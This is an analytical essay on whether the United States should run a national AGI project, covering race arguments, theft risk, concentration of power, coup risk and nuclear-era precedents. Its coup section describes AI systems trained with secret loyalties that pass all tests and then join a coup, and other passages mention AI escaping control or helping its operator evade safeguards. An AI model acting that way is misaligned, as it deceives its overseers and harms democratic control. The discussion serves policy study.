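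Ownership alone would give the government much less control than these orders did. In June, Trump told reporters that he wanted a "partnership" with the AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of them, though no legal mechanism for this existed. Altman floated a 5 per cent stake for public funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A government with 5 per cent of the shares would collect dividends but have no more say over the weights than any other small shareholder.

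### Whether one project would be faster

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western developers or shutting down all but the leader. They call the paper a rough research note, and they reason about likely effects without using data.

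The main reason to expect a single project to move faster is that it could pool every company's chips. Suppose four companies have equal computing power and each doubles its supply every year. A merged project would start with four times as much as any one of them, an amount each company would need two years to reach alone. But pooling provides this gain only once, and Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, drawbacks that would last as long as the project did.

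If merging the developers into one project put the United States six months further ahead, but bureaucracy then made its research a quarter slower, the project would lose about a week of progress every month and the extra lead would be gone after two years. If China responded by working a tenth faster, it would be gone in about 17 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a merger helps most if AGI arrives soon afterwards. However, that is also when it would be most harmful to spend months moving researchers to a secure site and checking their backgrounds.

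China might well respond if the United States centralised AGI development. Hadshar and Davidson think China could merge its own developers, possibly more efficiently than the Americans. It could also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and might even attack the project itself. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

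A longer lead could make the race less dangerous. The United States could pause at the most important time, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and use the months to make its systems safe without losing its lead. But officials who had merged a whole industry to beat China might find it hard to tell voters that the project was pausing.

Merging the companies would also end the race between them, which should leave more time for safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

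### Whether one project would be safer from theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and better access to the government's own specialists. It would probably need these advantages, because a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to keep their model weights from a determined state without government help. RAND grades security from one to five. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

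Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why a government could not provide strong security to several companies at once or require them to buy it, though they say they are not experts. They also point out that some security weaknesses grow with size. If ten thousand people work on AGI, a spy could try to bribe any of them, whether they work for one employer or five.

A single project would also be a more tempting target, so thieves would try harder, and perhaps earlier, before the defences were ready. A reader of the study doubted that early thefts would matter much, since a model that can't yet automate research or build weapons is of limited use. This seems right for a single theft, but a spy who gets in early may still have access when better models arrive.

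One commenter objected that several developers are only as secure as the worst of them. Suppose five have equally good models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 41 per cent. A single project would be much safer, even if thieves tried harder and its risk were 20 per cent. But if strict rules cut each developer's risk to 4 per cent, the total would fall to about 18 per cent, slightly less than for the single project. So the security case for merging depends on whether a government that could protect one project would be unable to protect five.

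China would also be the least likely to give up trying to steal the weights, because it has more resources and a stronger motive than almost anyone else who might want them. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralising is more likely to keep the weights from weaker states and criminals than from China. Keeping superintelligence away from criminals would be very valuable, but it does little to support the case for centralising in order to beat China.

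### What one project would do to power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. Some of the danger comes from removing competitors. A single government project would have their chips and staff, and hardly anyone outside it would have both the skill to detect misconduct and a reason to expose it.

People outside a single project would also have less access to advanced AI. A company with rivals has to sell good models quickly and cheaply or lose customers, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind systems that could run a business, conduct research or defend a country. People without them would be in a weak position to bargain with people who had them.

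The project would also become closely tied to the government. It could have the president's full attention, which five companies would have to share. The developer and the state would gain each other's resources, and neither could easily check the other. This might make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize the state.

Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and Congress could ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in newspapers. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition, because a monopoly that sells its models only to comply with a rule can ask for the rule to be changed, while a company with competitors has to sell its models to avoid bankruptcy. They had seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

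They mention one case in which a single project might spread power more widely. If separate companies would have put the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, and merging them slowed the country down, China would keep more of its power. This would be an odd argument for a supporter of racing to use, because it treats slowing the United States down as a benefit.

### An uncertain conclusion

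Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also argue that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

They also list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, or regulation would not stop private companies from racing recklessly. Someone might also design safeguards that work. They put the risk of AI itself taking over at under 10 per cent, lower than many others do. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher might accept a lot of concentrated power for a small improvement in safety.

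A merger could lengthen the American lead if China were unable to speed up in response. This is plausible, since in 2025 China had only about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States. But if China lacks the chips to speed up, it is also less of a threat, and the United States has less need of an emergency project to beat it.

Hadshar and Davidson don't share Aschenbrenner's belief that a government project is inevitable, though they agree that an early, well-run merger would be better than a late, bad one. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for at least a second. A government can get what it needs for national security through contracts. And to prevent one company from pulling far ahead, it could require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the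 effective computing power of its best. (Every buyer would be another place for spies to look, so this remedy would make theft easier.)

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A central project could train the basic models, test their safety and let private companies adapt them and sell versions nearly as good as the best. Or several companies could work separately but need a central body's permission before training anything much more capable. These two designs combine features of the forms in the table, and an official deciding between "one" and "several" might easily overlook them.

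This leaves premise 4 of the race argument unproven. The argument requires that a national project would make the United States more likely to be first, and the study shows at most that it might.

### What readers objected to

One reader thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably slow AI progress enormously. Another brought up the Manhattan Project, but the reply was that it had replaced almost no earlier effort, so it showed the value of doing something over doing nothing. Nuclear fusion seemed a closer parallel. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs. Then the supporters of large tokamaks, machines that confine hot gas in a magnetic ring, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Someone else replied that fusion may just have been hard, and that it needed better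 magnets and materials before anybody could succeed. If so, the field centralised because it was difficult and expensive, and centralising didn't cause the delay.

The fusion story can't settle whether one project would be much slower. If it would, premise 4 is false and the race argument fails. But some people who fear superintelligence would then want a national project because the delay would leave more time to make AI safe. Davidson answered that he did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything indiscriminately, because competent people would need to put the most urgent safety work first.

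A second objection is that more developers mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If each of five has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because developers using similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes and a competitor might spot an error in time. One commenter thought that if AI was likely to escape human control, all that really mattered was how careful the first developer to reach superintelligence was. On that view, a merger is worthwhile only if it puts more careful people in charge.

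Any real government project would have a particular president and director, but officials often compare an ideal project with the companies as they actually are. Several readers weren't optimistic about who the president and director would be. One had begun a similar article, but stopped weighing the advantages of a single project after considering whom the Trump administration might choose to lead it.

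Another reader thought the study overstated the importance of access, since people could wait a few more years for the best AI. The authors answered that they were worried about what could happen during the wait, not the wait itself. If some people had extremely powerful AI for a few years while others had none, the first group could end up permanently in charge.

### A company more powerful than a government

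Another argument for state control does not depend on premise 4. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that a private company could become stronger than the government meant to regulate it. In an intelligence explosion, the few months that now separate the leading companies could become a vast difference in ability, and competitors and governments might be unable to resist the leader's systems.

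A government will need AI to defend itself against AI. Cotra compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's systems were far ahead, the army and the police would have to rely on that company. Its AI might secretly be loyal to the chief executive, which would be like having a staff of foreign double agents. Or the company might refuse to sell its best systems and instead use them to invent weapons that threatened even the American armed forces.

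Premise 1 applies to companies as well as states. Anyone who believes that the first builder of superintelligence could overpower every rival has to consider that the builder may be a firm in California, which could then overpower the American government. This is a particular problem for advocates of racing through private firms, because a win by one of those firms would create this danger.

Cotra does not ask for nationalisation. She considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law above the company, with controls to prevent anyone from secretly changing that. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules. One commenter instead expected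 the government to take partial or full control of the companies, with the president's officials deciding whom the models obeyed, and noted that this would bring its own dangers.

Ackerman does want nationalisation. In the column he published on 30 October 2026, he argues that the owners of the AI companies can't be trusted with the technology. Some of their own researchers believe it might kill everyone, and continue to build it. He is also angry about a draft bill from Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. (A threshold for blocking a model need not make smaller harms legal, since other laws may still punish them.)

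In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarifies that his plan, which readers had mistaken for a bailout, would pay the owners nothing. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to take control. That Act is better suited to directing companies than to confiscating them. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the country was at war in Korea. Ackerman could still be right about who should control AI, and Congress could pass a law authorizing the seizures.

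Others reach similar conclusions from very different beliefs. Schneier and Sanders, who regard AGI as a fanciful goal, would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them, because the companies' models would be too useful to lose. Altman has mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The American left is divided. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports public ownership partly because AI may destroy so many livelihoods, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that employers would use AI to cheapen labour whoever owned the technology.

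### The case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects any state ownership of AI, even small shareholdings. He expects officials to choose which firms and designs to support, and firms to focus on pleasing those officials. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn took charge of it in the late 1970s, decided that it was protecting airlines from competition, and helped to abolish it.

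He also fears for free speech. People increasingly learn about the world through AI, and a government with influence over the developers could affect their models' answers about politics. Even a small formal role can give officials a lot of influence. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A president could put similar pressure on an AI company whose chatbot's answers were critical of him.

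Thierer's history is stronger on consumer markets than on large research projects. American governments have made bad airline policy and run very good space programmes, and building AGI in one project might resemble either. His argument is even weaker as an answer to Cotra. He relies on competition to prevent concentrated power, but she describes what happens after one company has left its competitors behind. Taxes and general regulation, which he prefers to public ownership, work only while the state can still enforce them.

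Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, specifically oppose a secret, military project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They object partly because they think democracy depends on spreading power out and secrecy would make the public suspicious of AI. They compare this with nuclear power, which they say people still associate with the bomb even though it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also warn that a contest to build power stations and data centres would favour China, which planned to build 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

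Chessen and Martell still want the government to do a great deal. Their model is the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian and, by their estimate, cost about the same share of GDP each year as the Manhattan Project. An Apollo programme for AGI would pay for research that companies neglect, including safety, and for energy, data and help for small businesses that want to use AI. It would also be a national AGI project under the broad definition, which includes any government-funded effort to build AGI. Their argument is therefore stronger against secrecy and central command than against a large public role. Their plan would not remove Cotra's worry, because private companies could still own the most powerful models.

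People would still have reason to fear an overly powerful company even if China gave up AI. Anthropic or OpenAI could still become more powerful than the American government, and Ackerman would still object to the company's owners. Most of Thierer's reply would also still apply, since cronyism and censorship don't require a foreign enemy. But the reason for taking control affects what kind of project a government should build. A government that fears China will want secrecy and speed, while one that fears its own companies has no need to hurry and should want outsiders to be able to see what the project is doing.

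## What a national project could do to self-government at home

Premise 3 is that an adversary's dominance would be much worse than one's own. When Americans give a moral reason for this, it is nearly always that the United States is a democracy and China is not. That reason only works if the United States remains a democracy after winning. A government afraid of China would want its project to be fast, secret and under central command, and democracies normally have good reasons to restrict all three.

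### From foreign armies to fellow citizens

Katzke and Futerman think that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy its supporters want to protect. Their argument in *The Manhattan Trap* has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would let whoever controls it overpower any foreign army.
2. A system that can do this can also overpower the army, police and intelligence agencies of its own country.
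3. Only a few people would control it, whether they ran a company, led the project or belonged to the security services.
4. Congress and the courts could not force those people to obey, so self-government would last only as long as they allowed it.
5. A race makes the danger worse, because the project has to finish quickly and in secret, before anyone has worked out how to restrain its controllers.

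Katzke and Futerman take step 1 from supporters of racing and accept it for the sake of argument. Step 2 mostly follows. A flawless missile shield would be an exception, since it could make China's nuclear weapons useless without helping anyone arrest a senator. But most supporters expect the advantage to come from a general ability to plan, invent, break into networks and command machines, and someone could use that ability at home too.

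Step 3 is the weakest. The American armed forces could have overthrown Congress at any time in the past century, and they have never tried. One reason is that more than a million people serve in them, and no general could count on enough of them to go along. So a state can have overwhelming force that no small group inside it is free to use. Katzke and Futerman say who might control a superintelligence, but they say little about why the engineers, guards and officials around those people couldn't refuse to help.

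*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* has the same gap. It describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand the system over, DARPA can refuse. The scenario is convincing once the AI obeys only the head of the programme, but it is harder to see how one person would gain that control.

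*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that by the time the public understood what a crash programme had built, the new power structure would already exist. It also argues that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles would take political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for philosophy or ethics.

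Some of the secrecy already exists without a national project. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

Good people in charge would help, but the danger would continue for as long as the system could be abused. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that whoever controlled the system would use it against the constitution, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years would be about 33 per cent.

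### How AI could replace the people who stop coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, provides much of what step 3 lacks. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

People trying to seize power have always needed helpers. In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. They needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Members of Alpha, the KGB's elite commando unit, refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Thirty years earlier, four French generals had seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding anyone to help the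 generals, and many obeyed.

The first danger *AI-Enabled Coups* describes is that AI could replace soldiers and civil servants. If machines did their work and obeyed whoever headed the army or the government, that leader would no longer have to persuade anybody.

Copies of one AI system would also be much less likely than people to disagree with each other. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is under 3 per cent. Ten copies of one AI system, each with the same 30 per cent chance of refusing, would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all ten comply would be nearly 70 per cent.

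Fear of China gives commanders a reason to replace people with AI sooner. If Chinese weapons could choose targets and fire within seconds, an American army that waited for human approval might lose. Commanders would also be tempted to remove any rule that let a weapon refuse orders, because a weapon that refuses an illegal order might also refuse a legal one in battle.

A second danger is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could train systems that behave normally in every test but serve him when it matters. In one of the paper's examples, a military robot passes its security checks and joins a coup after the army deploys it. If AI systems built their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

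Secrecy would make this easier, since fewer outsiders could inspect the systems, and the project would probably divide the work so that few insiders saw all of it. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* reports that the Manhattan Project's own counterintelligence network monitored every site and the workers with security clearance. A similar network might catch an American plotter as well as a Chinese spy, but its officers would be looking mainly for foreign agents and would find it hard to investigate the director they worked for.

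The third danger is exclusive access. A few people might have systems far better than anyone else's at inventing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. These people would not need to control the army at the start, because they could build up their power until they were ready to act. Fear of a rival makes exclusive access seem responsible, because a Chinese spy would have fewer people to bribe if fewer could use the best model. But restricting access this way would also keep out congressional investigators, judges and independent scientists. The dispute over whether to have one project or many is partly about whether several competing developers would reduce this danger.

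Developers, like soldiers, can sometimes refuse to do what a government wants. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost federal business when the Pentagon declined to give those assurances. The Pentagon went ahead with OpenAI, according to the Toda Peace Institute. OpenAI says it shares some of Anthropic's principles, including opposition to mass domestic surveillance, but the deployment is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforces them. The case suggests that a company's refusal is a weak check when the government can find another supplier, and there might be no company to refuse if the government ran the only project.

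Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and robots are still poor at most physical work. For now, anyone trying to seize the United States by force would need a lot of people to hold buildings and guard prisoners. A president already in office would need fewer people, because he wouldn't have to seize buildings and could use AI to monitor opponents or carry out orders that officials would have refused. The paper therefore gives good reasons to think step 3 could become true, but doesn't show how likely this is.

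### Whether a constitution could bind such power

Andy Hall's *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) describes constitutions as a way to deter abuse of power, chiefly by dividing that power. Hall cites Polybius, the Greek historian of the Roman Republic, who thought Rome was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each resist the others. Polybius thought this mattered more than the virtue of individual Romans.

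OpenAI's founders worried about the same problem. In an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Hall recalls that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk in 2017 to oppose a structure under which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to.

Dividing power works only if each part is strong enough to resist the others. A court can make a president release a prisoner because officials expect consequences if they ignore its order. If the president had an AI system stronger than every other institution combined, he could ignore the court without being punished.

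In their 2024 article "Bounding Power ~∞", the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh examine whether republican constitutionalism, the tradition of preventing any ruler from becoming a despot, can deal with power on this scale. Katzke and Futerman draw on the article to argue that superintelligence may give its controllers more power than any institutions could limit. If they are right, citizens could hope at best for enlightened despotism, in which the controllers govern well because they want to.

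But even if a superintelligence has almost unlimited power that can't be divided, it may be possible to divide control over it so that no one person has unlimited power. The United States can require two officers to turn keys before a nuclear missile is launched. A constitution could in principle require the president, Congress and a court to approve certain uses of a superintelligence.

Safeguards on a superintelligence would be hard to enforce. Someone with access to the system could ask it how to get round any rule, whereas an officer at a missile base can't get the missile's help in bypassing the second launch key. The people who maintained the system might be able to change it without telling Congress, and Congress would probably need AI of its own to find out. A constitution might still work, but the safeguards would have to be ready before the system was, and the aim of a race is to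 have the system ready as soon as possible.

### What happened after the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how much power a democracy can recover after building a weapon in secret. CAFE notes that President Roosevelt could justify hiding the $2 billion programme from most of Congress because the country was fighting for survival. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. He learned what it was for only after he became president in April 1945.

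President Truman did not at first control each use of the bomb. The July 1945 order to the air force let it drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. After the second attack, he reserved the decision for himself. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

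Congress recovered a great deal of control within a year of the war's end. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed the Senate's approval. A joint committee of both houses oversaw the commission. For a few years, the commission even kept the weapons' nuclear cores, while the military kept the casings and other parts, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

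But the Act did not specify who could order an attack. It let the president transfer weapons to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required, as CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* recounts. According to an extract on CrimeReads from the historian Alex Wellerstein's work, the question was still unsettled in 1948. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, wondered whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise atomic attacks themselves. That September the National Security Council answered that the president would decide.

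Many people at the time saw this as a safeguard against generals. When Truman seemed to suggest in November 1950 that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use the bomb in Korea, the public protested. The White House quickly announced that only the president could authorise its use, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Supporters of a government AGI project can similarly argue today that it is better to have an elected president in command than the head of a company.

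The president's power has lasted much longer than the circumstances that produced it. No law explicitly grants it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* finds that it rests largely on policy tradition, although officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Wellerstein and another historian, Avner Cohen, whom Bunk quotes, trace it to decisions that the executive branch and the military made in secret during the Cold War.

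Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the US president can still order a nuclear launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's agreement. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI company heads' power to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

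Congress still controls the money, but it has not always used that control well. Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, describes the Sentinel, a missile meant to replace the Minuteman III. The Pentagon's estimate of its cost rose from $77.7 billion in 2020 to $140.9 billion in 2024. By law, a rise that large ends a programme unless the Pentagon certifies that it should continue, and the Pentagon did so. In 2025 the air force disclosed that it would also need new silos for all 400 missiles. John Garamendi is a Democratic congressman who has opposed the Sentinel for years, so he is not a neutral source, but he blames Congress as much as the Pentagon. He complains that members ask what the military needs when they should be deciding what the weapons are for.

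The United States therefore returned the production of nuclear weapons to civilians and their funding to open legislation, but it did not give Congress back the decision to use them. Much of the information stayed secret, and the 1946 Act made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. The military also regained custody of the weapons during the 1950s.

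All the same, American democracy survived, partly because nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country. A president can't use a warhead to count votes or run a newspaper, and people still have to carry out the launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. It clearly did not want its launch officers to judge their orders, but it still needed officers to carry them out. A superintelligence might not need anyone to carry out its owner's orders, and the owner could use it at home every day.

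The timing of the 1946 Act is also discouraging, because Congress regained control of the bomb programme only after Germany and Japan had surrendered. A race with China might never reach a point at which everyone agrees that the emergency is over. If the United States won and then used its lead to hold China down, its government could argue for decades that the project was too important to share with Congress.

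### Why an American victory could still be much better

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still prefer an American victory. The United States has competitive elections, independent courts, state governments that the president doesn't control, and newspapers that make their reputations by embarrassing officials. Its officers swear to support the constitution, while China's army swears loyalty to the Communist Party, which also controls the courts and permits no organised opposition. In 2018 China removed the limit on how many terms its president could serve. If Xi Jinping had a superintelligence, he would not need a coup to take full control, because few institutions could check him.

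The American record with the atomic bomb also helps the supporters' case. During the country's four-year monopoly, its leaders did not use the bomb to conquer the Soviet Union or to end elections at home. Checks on presidential power have also worked. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes, and he obeyed and resigned.

Rich democracies have generally proved hard to overthrow. Adam Przeworski and other political scientists found that from 1950 to 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. There have been exceptions since, such as Turkey, where the elected president has dismantled many of the limits on his own power. But a supporter can reasonably say that the United States starts from a much safer position than almost any other country, and certainly than China.

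Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a liberal and democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, and they cite Xi and Vladimir Putin as examples of what happens without checks on power. But they doubt whether the United States would stay liberal and democratic. Aschenbrenner trusts the wisdom of the American founders, but he would have to answer the same doubt, because the founders' main idea was to prevent this much power from collecting in one place.

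Their argument therefore does not show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one. Suppose a controlled American superintelligence had a 30 per cent chance of ending self-government, while a Chinese one would certainly leave the world under a dictatorship. If one of the two had to win, anybody who cares about democracy should still prefer the United States. The domestic danger matters because nobody has shown that one of them must win soon. It makes victory less valuable and so gives a government less reason to run the other risks of racing.

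The comparison with China also depends on how the United States works today. Its courts have authority partly because officials obey them, and its democracy is safe partly because a coup would need thousands of helpers. AI could weaken both protections. An American director would probably have grown up thinking that dictatorship was wrong, and that belief might still help, but somebody willing to seize power in Washington would not be a typical American.

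The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that centralising AI gives up a democracy's best advantage. On this view, the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state loses nothing at home by concentrating power. The claim about centralisation is doubtful, since the United States and Britain put much of their economies under central direction in the Second World War and outproduced Germany. But the argument is right that centralising harms a democracy, because every check it removes in order to compete makes its own victory less different from its rival's.

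### Countries that have no vote

Most people live in neither the United States nor China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls imminent superintelligence an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. That includes Brazil, India and France as well as the loser of the race.

A democracy can be accountable to its own citizens and to nobody else. Britain gradually extended the vote to more men, and then to women, while it ruled India without giving most Indians a vote. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala. Guatemalans could not vote in American elections, and few American voters knew what their government had done.

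American control of AI has already affected other countries. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 left two of its best models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Losing a chatbot for that long is an inconvenience, but a similar order would be much worse for a country whose hospitals and banks depended on the system, and that country's government would have no say in it.

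Still, it has usually mattered to other countries which great power dominated them. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, and they did. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest. The French could reasonably conclude from this that American dominance would be far safer than Soviet or Chinese dominance. Guatemalans, whose elected government fell in a CIA-backed coup in 1954, might see much less difference.

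Third countries also have a reason to care whether American democracy survives. Voters, courts and journalists have sometimes restrained American policy abroad, as they did in the later years of the Vietnam War. A president who no longer needed voters would be free of that restraint. Countries outside Aschenbrenner's proposed alliance would be relying on an American promise to share the benefits, and they could not enforce that promise.

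### Adding the domestic risk to the calculation

Katzke and Futerman's example leaves out the danger to self-government at home. It compares a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds AGI with a 20 per cent chance that China goes ahead if the United States doesn't. It treats loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad.

As an illustration, let *h* be the chance that a superintelligence under American control ends American self-government, and assume that this would be as bad as the other two outcomes. The United States keeps control in 90 per cent of cases, so the total chance of disaster if it builds is 0.10 + 0.90*h*. Building is worse than holding back when

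0.10 + 0.90*h* > 0.20

which means when *h* is above about 11 per cent. At *h* = 5 per cent the total is 14.5 per cent, and the United States should still build. At 20 per cent the total is 28 per cent, and it should not.

The numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a lot when they change. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Building is worse once *h* exceeds |
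|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The risk of losing control is 5%, not 10% | 16% |
| The chance that China goes ahead is 40%, not 20% | 33% |
| Losing self-government at home is half as bad as the other outcomes | 22% |
| It is a tenth as bad | Never |
| If both countries hold back, American self-government still has a 10% chance of ending | 20% |

The assumption supporters are most likely to reject is that the two outcomes are equally bad. An American might prefer a home-grown autocrat to a foreign one, and the home-grown autocrat might at least leave most people alone. If losing self-government at home were only a tenth as bad as Chinese dominance, no value of *h* could make restraint the better choice in this example. But someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be so terrible because it would mean losing freedom would find it harder to set the figure that low.

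The last row covers the possibility that holding back is also dangerous. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of technologies that AI is almost certain to change. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that better surveillance could make the state despotic, or that private groups with powerful AI could make it too weak to govern. Some of this could happen without superintelligence, so only the extra danger that a national project creates should count against it.

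The comparison also depends on the assumption that losing control is no worse than being dominated. Losing control could kill everyone, while people living under a dictatorship might one day get rid of it. Suppose China is as likely to lose control as the United States. Its 20 per cent chance of going ahead then divides into a 2 per cent chance of lost control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. If losing control counts as a harm of 1 and dominance is 40 per cent as bad, holding back has an expected harm of 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.4, or about 0.09. Building has an expected harm of at least 0.10, so it is worse even if it poses no risk to American democracy. If China were much more careless than the United States, building could easily be the better choice.

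A government deciding whether to start a project faces a different choice from one about to finish, because it might not win. Suppose that with a project, the United States has a 70 per cent chance of being first and China wins otherwise, and that without one, China has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence. Under the other assumptions of the original example, starting the project is worse than not starting it once *h* exceeds about 21 per cent.

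People in a third country may have a reason to want the United States to hold back even if American democracy survives. If an American victory means American dominance, a Brazilian could replace *h* in the original formula with a number for how bad that would be, compared with dominance by China. Anyone who puts the number above 11 per cent has such a reason. Someone who expects the United States to win and leave other countries alone would choose a much lower number.

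The two American risks are also connected. A superintelligence that does exactly what its operators want is less likely to escape control, but more useful to an operator who wants to seize power. If a new training method made the system more obedient, it might cut the risk of losing control from 10 to 5 per cent but raise *h* from 10 to 20 per cent. The total risk from building would then rise from 19 to 24 per cent, even though the safety engineers had succeeded at their task, because nobody had settled whom the system should obey.

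## How preparing for a race can bring on a race or a war

If the United States starts a national AGI project because it fears China, China has a new reason to fear the United States and start its own. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind. Both can end up in more danger than before, even if both only wanted to be left alone.

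In the classic account of the security dilemma, published in 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A bunker is useful only for defence, but tanks bought to defend a border can also cross it. AI is more like the tank, because a data centre that trains a model to design vaccines could train another to plan attacks. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, adds in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues that outsiders can't count AI progress as they count missiles, because most of it is in data, private code and computing clusters. It is less clear that AI would make attacking easier than defending. That depends largely on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

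Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that American racing would push China to race too, both by making Chinese officials more afraid that the United States would dominate them and by persuading them, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint was hopeless. Premise 2, that an adversary is racing or soon will, could then become true because the United States had acted on it. American officials would probably see the new Chinese project as proof that they had been right.

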